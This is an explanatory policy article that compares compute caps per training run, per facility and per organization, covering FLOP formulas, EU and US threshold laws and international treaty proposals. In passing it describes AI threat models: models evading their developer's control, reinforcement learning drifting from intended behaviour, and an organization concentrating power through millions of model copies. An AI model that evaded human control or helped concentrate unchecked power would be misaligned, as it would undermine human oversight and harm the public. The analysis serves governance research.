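# Compute caps per training run, per facility and per organization compared

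## What compute is, what a cap is, and the two dangers

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that may be used for artificial intelligence. Proposals would apply it to a single training run, a single facility, or everything one organization holds. Some proponents fear that a large enough training run will produce a model nobody can control, and others fear that whoever owns most of the chips will become more powerful than everyone else. Almost no law in force sets such a limit. Laws that mention computing power mostly use it to decide which developers must report, test or publish, and they let the training go ahead.

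### Chips, clusters and their uses

People in the field use "compute" to mean either the hardware itself or the amount of calculation it performs on a task, a distinction made in the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The hardware consists mostly of specialized processors, particularly graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Analysts often use the H100, a GPU made by the American company Nvidia, as a yardstick. They convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed.

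One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster and run it as a single machine. The links between the chips, called the interconnect, matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. During training, each chip typically works on its own slice of the data or holds its own slice of the model, and the chips have to exchange results repeatedly. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle while they wait for those results.

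A developer uses compute for training, research experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by exposing it to data. It starts with a long "pre-training" phase on broad data, followed by fine-tuning and other refinements. Research experiments are trial runs, many of them abandoned, that show a laboratory what works. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* puts cumulative inference compute as much as several orders of magnitude above training compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, shift the balance further toward inference because much of their compute goes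 into each query, as Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

These uses are hard to separate. The same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next, and accounting rules can blur the distinction further. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models count the operations used to generate private synthetic data toward a model's training total, even if the data is discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count, although writing them would ordinarily be called inference. Exploratory research need not count, because it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". A laboratory could therefore use more compute on experiments than on its final run without counting the experiments toward any model's total.

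One reason to regulate AI through compute is that more training compute has reliably produced better models. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and parameters grow together, though its practical abilities improve less predictably. Compute is also much easier to keep from people than data or algorithms. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that large clusters are hard to hide, that chips can be counted, that a government can withhold them from a particular buyer, and that very few companies can make them.

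### Units, and the formula that connects them

Total FLOP, FLOP/s and chips held are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and a job's total FLOP is the amount of calculation it took. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. Chips held is a count of hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares total FLOP to the distance a car has traveled. By extension, FLOP/s is the car's speed, and chips held is the size of the fleet.

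Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work the conversion for a single chip. An A100, an older Nvidia model with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs flat out for a week. Real chips do not run flat out, because they wait for data and for each other, so the Commission's version of the calculation includes a term for utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average:

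**training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

Take 10,000 H100s. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip, which rounds to 10^15. Suppose 40 percent utilization and a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A hundred thousand of these chips, equally well used, would reach the same total in nine days, while a thousand would need about two and a half years. A limit on the total alone therefore lets the developer choose between using more chips and taking more time.

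Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. For many large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Neither method is exact, and the Commission asks only that a developer's estimate be accurate to within 30 percent.

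### Caps and triggers

A cap is a limit that nobody may lawfully exceed, whereas a trigger threshold is a level above which duties begin, such as reporting, testing or applying for a license. For example, a port sets a trigger if it requires every ship above a certain tonnage to take on a pilot, and a cap if it turns those ships away.

The three designs apply the ceiling to different parts of the formula:

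- A **per-run cap** limits the total FLOP that a developer may use to train one model.
- A **per-facility cap** limits the chips, the combined speed or the interconnect of one site or cluster.
- A **per-entity cap** limits the total compute that one organization owns, controls or uses, across all its sites and for all purposes.

An allocation cap, a variant of the per-entity cap, limits the share of an organization's compute that may go to a given use, such as building better AI.

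The best-known numbers in AI law are thresholds that trigger duties for developers. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

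In the United States, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies planning or conducting training above it had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate clause required reports on large clusters. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records.

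Neither rule limited the size of a training run. According to Maldonado, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model past 10^26 in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A cap at 10^26 would prohibit all of these models.

The number has to be more accurate for a cap than for a trigger, because a badly placed trigger causes some needless paperwork or a missed inspection, while a badly placed cap bans a harmless model or permits a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the risk it poses, and they advise against using it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. They do allow precautionary measures based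 on compute, provided that regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. Thresholds can miss risky models. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis of California's law cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time fell below the law's 10^26 threshold even though a US government testing center had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

### The law at the end of 2026

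The European threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. The Commission can amend it without new legislation, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but as of April it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Of these powers, restricting access comes closest to a stop, but it applies to a model's availability on the market,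 and crossing 10^25 is not in itself an offense.

Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have trigger laws that apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so company size matters as well as the size of the run. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper would go further and regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models, as governments regulate banks and insurers. This still would not be a per-entity cap, because a company can be supervised without any limit on the chips it owns.

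Federal policy has moved away from binding controls. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, and forbids federal agencies from requiring licenses or preclearance (Defense One, 2026). This rules out even the stronger kinds of trigger unless Congress acts.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would write the 10^26 threshold into federal law and count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) toward it. Developers that exceed the threshold and also meet spending and revenue tests would have to publish a safety framework and pay for independent audits. The bill lets the responsible official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is odd, because better training methods steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires. LegiScan, a legislation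 tracker, lists the bill as pending before a House committee.

### Two dangers

**Catastrophic training risk** is the risk that a training run yields a model able to cause mass harm or escape human control. It concerns what one model can do. The *FRONTIER Act*'s version is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it. This is sensible because thieves can copy a finished model that its owner never meant to release.

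Part of the worry is that nobody knows beforehand exactly what a training run will produce. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the scoring is all-or-nothing, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may well be right, but steady improvement is only limited reassurance if an ability becomes dangerous only once it works.

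**Accumulation of power** means that one organization or small group gains, through its AI, a capacity to act that others cannot check. The relevant quantity is how much AI work the organization can command compared with everyone else. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a third of what training on that token takes. At the same 40 percent utilization (optimistic for inference), the 10,000 H100s from the earlier example could run a trillion-parameter model at about two million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. An organization with a hundred such clusters could run four million copies and do a hundred times as much work as an organization with one, even though each copy would be no more capable.

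This danger depends on how much compute an organization has relative to others, so doubling every organization's compute would leave it roughly unchanged, while allowing all of them to do larger and possibly more dangerous training runs. Heim and colleagues warn that centralized control over compute invites abuse by governments and regulators as well as companies. Frontier AI law barely addresses this danger. According to Maldonado's summary, the American statutes cover mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the EU's code of practice covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither list includes an organization becoming too strong to oppose without causing any such incident.

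The two dangers often go together, since whoever has the most chips can usually train the most capable model and run the most experiments toward the next one. But either can occur alone. A small laboratory could rent the 10,000 chips for 90 days, train a model that turns out to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and return the chips. The laboratory would then have no compute and no power over anyone, but the model would still exist. A narrow system might need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at the task after fewer than 10^23 training operations, as Heim and colleagues note.

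A company could own half the world's AI chips and use no compute for training. Instead, it could download a model whose parameters are public and run tens of millions of copies to do research, trading, software development and lobbying. Even if each copy obeyed its instructions and refused to help with weapons, rivals and eventually governments would be unable to match the volume of work.

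## A cap on a single training run

A per-run cap limits the total FLOP that goes into one model, whatever the number or speed of the chips. The hard part of writing such a rule is deciding which calculations count toward that total.

### What counts as one run

A developer may put one model through pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, then load the old parameters months later and resume pre-training. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov infers from published training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this. Several releases may then be snapshots of one long run, so a cap needs a rule for when, if ever, the compute count resets.

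The EU AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which includes everything the developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines count even synthetic data that the developer discards. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This is reasonable for a threshold that triggers duties, since the original developer already has duties of its own, but it would leave a large loophole in a cap. If eight companies in turn each added a third to the compute of the model they received, training the last model would have taken ten times the compute of the original.

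In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would cap training runs worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. They define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches over training settings. Any training after pre-training counts as a separate "post-training" run with a lower cap, as does any further training of models that existed before the treaty. The draft has no rule for adding successive post-training runs together. A developer who stopped just short of the cap, saved the model and started again would seem to comply with the text, although inspectors have to approve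 all but the smallest runs and could refuse.

It is harder to decide what to count in distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters, which took 10^26 FLOP to train, generates a trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training the student on it takes 6 × 10^22, at six operations. Scher and colleagues would count only the student's training, because generating text optimizes no parameters. The Commission's method includes both amounts, for a total of 4.6 × 10^23. A rule that also included the training of every model the student was derived from, including the teacher, would give more than 10^26.

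The ancestry rule best reflects where the student model got its abilities, but it would require records of every model whose writing ended up in the training data. Nobody has those records for text collected from the public internet. Scher and colleagues offer another way to stop distillation. They would restrict runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Their definition of techniques includes data generation, so the list could leave out distillation.

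A cap also requires smaller choices about how to count compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends counting every operation alike, whatever its numerical precision. Scher and colleagues use either the raw total or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot shrink the count by changing format. The Forum would leave out operations repeated only to save memory, as well as branches of a model that the developer discards. Excluding discarded branches is generous, because a developer who trains ten branches and keeps the best has used all ten to get a better model. The Commission, by contrast, counts discarded synthetic data.

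For reporting rules, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer report only the best variant of each base model in any six-month period. A cap cannot be relaxed in this way, because every variant that exceeds it is a violation.

### The proposed ceilings

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It could also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above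 10^24 FLOP.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training beyond a critical threshold, partly through limits built into the chips. They call 10^25 FLOP a ceiling, but in the regulatory proposals it comes from, that figure is a trigger for closer scrutiny. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP appears in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

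The last column below shows how long the 10,000 H100s of the earlier example, at 40 percent utilization, would take to reach each level.

| Level (FLOP) | Where it appears | Effect of exceeding it | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues, post-training only | Prohibition | 7 hours |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Prohibition | 3 days |
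| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues, citing other proposals | Closer scrutiny | 4 weeks |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Prohibition | 8 years |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, which makes them almost different policies. Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would halt frontier training at once and forbid developers to repeat much of what they had already done. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level by the middle of 2025. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download either. A ceiling of 10^27 would probably have stopped nothing that Anthropic has released. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26, and that a larger model, whose pre-training Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27.

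### The argument for capping the run

The case for a per-run cap rests on three claims and an inference:

- A model's capability rises with the compute used to train it.
- A dangerous model is already a danger when training ends, before anyone deploys it.
- A developer knows the size of a large run before starting it.
- Limiting the size of the run therefore limits the danger.

Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, and controls on inference are more invasive. They think a model that can do much of the work of AI research would also require controls on inference, because it could find training methods that make up for a shortage of chips. They therefore want to intervene at training, with the halt coming before either kind of model exists.

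A cap on new training runs may come late. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, estimates in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress, and the cap would leave the models that did this running. Some capability also arrives after training, when users find better prompts, connect a model to tools or let it use more computation per answer. These changes don't alter the model's parameters, so they don't count toward the compute of a training run.

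The strongest argument for a per-run cap is that a run's total compute can be estimated before training starts. A developer has to reserve chips for a known period, and the formula from the previous section converts that reservation into a total. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Tests on a finished model come too late for a rule against making it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that such tests miss the kinds of failure nobody thought to look for. A developer might extend a run beyond its planned size, but this matters little if someone keeps a running total, since training can stop when the total reaches the cap.

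That leaves the claim that capability rises with compute, which has had a difficult two years.

### Capability and compute in 2026

In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could still say that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, already didn't fit this pattern neatly, and the article suggested that regulators might also count reinforcement-learning or inference compute.

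On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN reports that he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Grok 3 had passed 10^26 FLOP almost two years earlier. Anthropic had expected its models to grow faster. In early 2025, it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future ones would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

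McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He thinks progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. He still calls compute an important foundation of AI development, but wants policy to consider a model's actual capability and the pace of AI-assisted research alongside the size of a run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. Crossing the threshold would trigger regulation, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes their training is less efficient. IT之家 notes that he has no access to their figures.

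According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for nearly every proposed agreement that relies on monitoring compute, because a frontier model may need fewer chips than the drafters assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. The word "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have exceeded 10^26. Nesov guesses that methods developed during 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three, so a model as strong as Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26.

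His numbers are guesses, but the distinction behind them is sound. McCandlish's statement shows that compute is a poor way to rank models from different companies or different years. A cap depends only on whether a developer with fixed methods gains from a larger run, which the statement doesn't rule out. The level of the cap also matters. A model trained with a little under 10^26 FLOP would be allowed under a cap of 10^26 or 10^27, but would use nearly a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

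#### Reinforcement learning

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, provides better evidence on how capability has shifted away from pre-training, though it argues for a different kind of limit. Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross those limits until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

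Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not register reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, the successor to o1, but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

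This objection applies less to a FLOP cap that counts every stage, because reinforcement learning uses operations like any other training. Counting it would raise o3's total, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much because developers keep the numbers secret. A cap on pre-training alone would have the fault Kaplan describes. It would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that a model's behavior drifts from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another problem from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use the time they gained to look for better ways to train.

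Capping FLOP has advantages over capping loss. According to 凤凰网科技's account of Kaplan's argument, a developer can easily make its loss figure look worse without weakening the model. Loss figures from different companies also aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their per-token loss. FLOP counts are easier to compare, once everyone follows the same counting rules.

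The wider trend fits the idea that reinforcement learning became a second source of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as it had before. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist breaks this down by company in a November 2026 addition to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up once, only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. On this reading, the simplest explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. Others credit Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents, and the data are too sparse to settle the question.

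Pre-training still matters, however. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new AI laws depended too heavily on pre-training scale, citing growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's own measurements now suggest the opposite. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the logarithmic form of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

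The curve alone is not enough to tell how much of the fall came from compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and more chips at the same time. This seems the natural starting assumption, and if it is right, compute accounts for a substantial part of the jump and a cap would have prevented some of it.

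#### Longer inference

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers also teaches a model to write long chains of reasoning, check them and try again, so its performance improves with the number of tokens it may write. These operations happen after training, so they don't count toward any run's total. A model with 200 billion parameters uses 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens and 4 × 10^18 FLOP to write one of ten million. The longer answer takes 10,000 times as much compute as the shorter one, but only 1/250,000 of the compute in a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

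A per-run cap thus limits how capable a model is with a given amount of inference compute, but not how much inference compute users can pay for. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the growing use of inference was an early sign that the technical situation might change, and that their proposed agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon.

### How fast algorithmic progress erodes a cap

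Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use the usual estimate, from a 2024 analysis of language models, that this compute falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after a little over four years, allow models as capable as those that take 10^26 FLOP to train today.

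Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly, on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave the same performance with 12 times less compute, and the newer recipes with 3.7 times less. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 per year, and the hundredfold erosion would take a little over seven years.

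This is probably an underestimate for the leading companies. Patel and Han used only public recipes and data, and left out reinforcement learning. Some methods also help much only in large runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might cut the compute needed by about 10 percent in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four in a run of 10^25. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would show little benefit from such a method.

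Scale-dependence could make a cap more effective. If the best methods work only in large runs, a cap denies developers their benefit and may keep anyone from discovering methods that emerge only at larger scales. Algorithmic progress would then slow, and estimates made while runs were growing would overstate how much it erodes the cap. The size of this effect matters a great deal, but the evidence is thin. Davidson concludes that scale-dependence is real but, based on his guess about how companies measure their gains, probably wouldn't greatly slow the runaway progress that AI researchers might produce without additional chips. He would like the companies to publish the data that could settle the question.

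Compute for experiments is a separate constraint on research. AI labor has so far sped up progress without running short of it, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strongest forms of the view that compute will hold research back. A shortage could still appear later, but a per-run cap would do little to cause one because it permits any number of experiments below the ceiling.

### Lowering the cap, limiting post-training, restricting research

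The obvious response to erosion is to lower the cap as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel do this regularly, guided by a broad set of capability tests. The panel would lower the cap when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. They consider such tests too unreliable to decide whether a particular model is safe, but good enough to measure how efficient training has become, with a substantial safety margin.

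The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either could undo a reduction by withholding its consent. The technical body gets its information from the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24, where improvements in method should show up as unexpectedly capable small models.

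If the cap keeps falling, it will eventually restrict training runs that ordinary people can do on their own hardware. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that falls by a factor of three each year reaches about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, can do 10^22 in about a week. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if algorithmic progress continues, consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

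The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training deals with models that already exist. Many of these used more than 10^24 FLOP in their original training, and because their parameters are public, a treaty cannot stop people from using them. It can forbid people from improving them with a large amount of further training. This rules out the most obvious way around the main ceiling, which would be to download a strong model and train it extensively with reinforcement learning. Whether 10^23 FLOP is low enough depends on how much that amount of training can improve a model. The limit ought to prevent improvements like the one from GPT-4o to o1, but without OpenAI's figures nobody can tell whether that step took less than 10^23 FLOP.

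Only restrictions on research directly address the advances that erode a cap. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and research into better AI chips. A research division would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain unrestricted as long as they did not advance general abilities.

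They dislike the idea but give three reasons for it. The first is the steady threefold annual gain. The second is the chance of a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is about two years of ordinary progress. The third is that a method unlike present machine learning might need so few chips that a limit on FLOP would be useless against it.

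Their enforcement plan relies on the fact that few people have the right skills. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical to frontier work. They suggest that governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

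This enforcement plan looks dated because it assumes that advancing the frontier takes scarce human experts, whom a government can find and question. If McCandlish is right that AI systems are taking on more of the research, a company could do restricted research with a handful of employees and many model copies. Inspectors would then have to examine inference to find out what the copies were working on, and a cap on training was supposed to make that intrusion unnecessary.

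### Any number of runs, any number of copies

All of these measures concern how capable one model can become. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent, which limited each American or Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. Like that treaty, which did not limit the number of tests, a per-run cap does not limit the number of runs. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could complete about 125 runs at the cap each year, and a company with ten times as many chips could complete about 1,250.

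Many of those runs might be experiments to find better methods. Others could train specialist models, such as one for chemistry and another for finding software flaws, with a program that sends each question to the right one. Under the Frontier Model Forum's counting rules, models that were never trained together count separately, so training the whole system could use a hundred times the permitted compute without breaking the cap.

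Running a finished model involves no training, so a company that stayed below the cap could run one copy or ten million without breaching it.

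## A cap on a single facility

A per-facility cap limits the machines at one site instead of the computation used to train one model. The owner may run any otherwise legal computation for any length of time, but only at a limited speed. Such a cap works mainly as a backstop for a ban on large training runs. A developer who breaks the ban on a small cluster may need years to finish, which gives inspectors that much time to detect the run.

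### Three ways to measure a site

The simplest cap limits the number of chips in a facility. Inspectors can check a limit of 10,000 H100s by walking through the building, but a plain count goes out of date when faster chips arrive. Drafters therefore convert the count into H100-equivalents or set the limit in FLOP/s.

A limit in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless it specifies the precision of the numbers, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise ones. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s could mean 100,000 H100s or 50,000. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. On 16-bit numbers a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the tenfold ratio makes sense only if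 the B200 is using 4-bit numbers.

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by using "total processing performance", a score that American export rules also use. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824 whether it does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,978 trillion 8-bit ones.

Limiting interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can exchange per second, lowers a cluster's utilization without changing its peak speed. This affects training much more than inference, since separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data. Aguirre would enforce the limit inside the chip, which would store a list of the other chips it may connect to and block connections to any others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international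 agreements and find that five restrict bandwidth or latency.

Al Ramiah and colleagues nonetheless think bandwidth is too complex and variable to be a clear trigger for a pause, and prefer FLOP or FLOP/s. A more basic difficulty is also that better software can recover some of the utilization lost to slow links, but it can't raise a chip's peak speed.

### What counts as one cluster

Any of these limits must define which machines it covers. For its reporting rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a cluster as a set of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Anyone who acquired or built a cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had, but could build as many as they liked. The requirement ended when the order was revoked in January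 2025.

At 16-bit precision, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in August 2024, ten months after Biden signed the order, had only about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, now owned by SpaceXAI, reached 100,000 the following month, and the record has since doubled every seven months. At that pace, the record would have passed a million in the second half of 2026.

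The order's definition applied only when all its conditions were met, so a company could have avoided it by putting some of its machines in a second data center or connecting them with slower links. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a briefing by Harned from the law firm Fenwick, notes that California's SB 1047 used the same bandwidth and speed but dropped the requirement of a single data center. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. A loose definition does limited harm in a reporting rule, where the result is a missing form, but in a cap it would let a company build what the law is meant to forbid.

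Scher and colleagues draw the boundary much more widely. Their treaty covers any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building therefore count as a cluster even with no cable between them, and so do two distant rooms of chips that share a job. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. They added the memory limit to hinder training across many small sites.

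### The argument from time

The main case for a per-facility cap is that it puts a lower bound on how long a forbidden training run must take. This bound, the minimum time to violation, comes from rearranging the formula for training compute:

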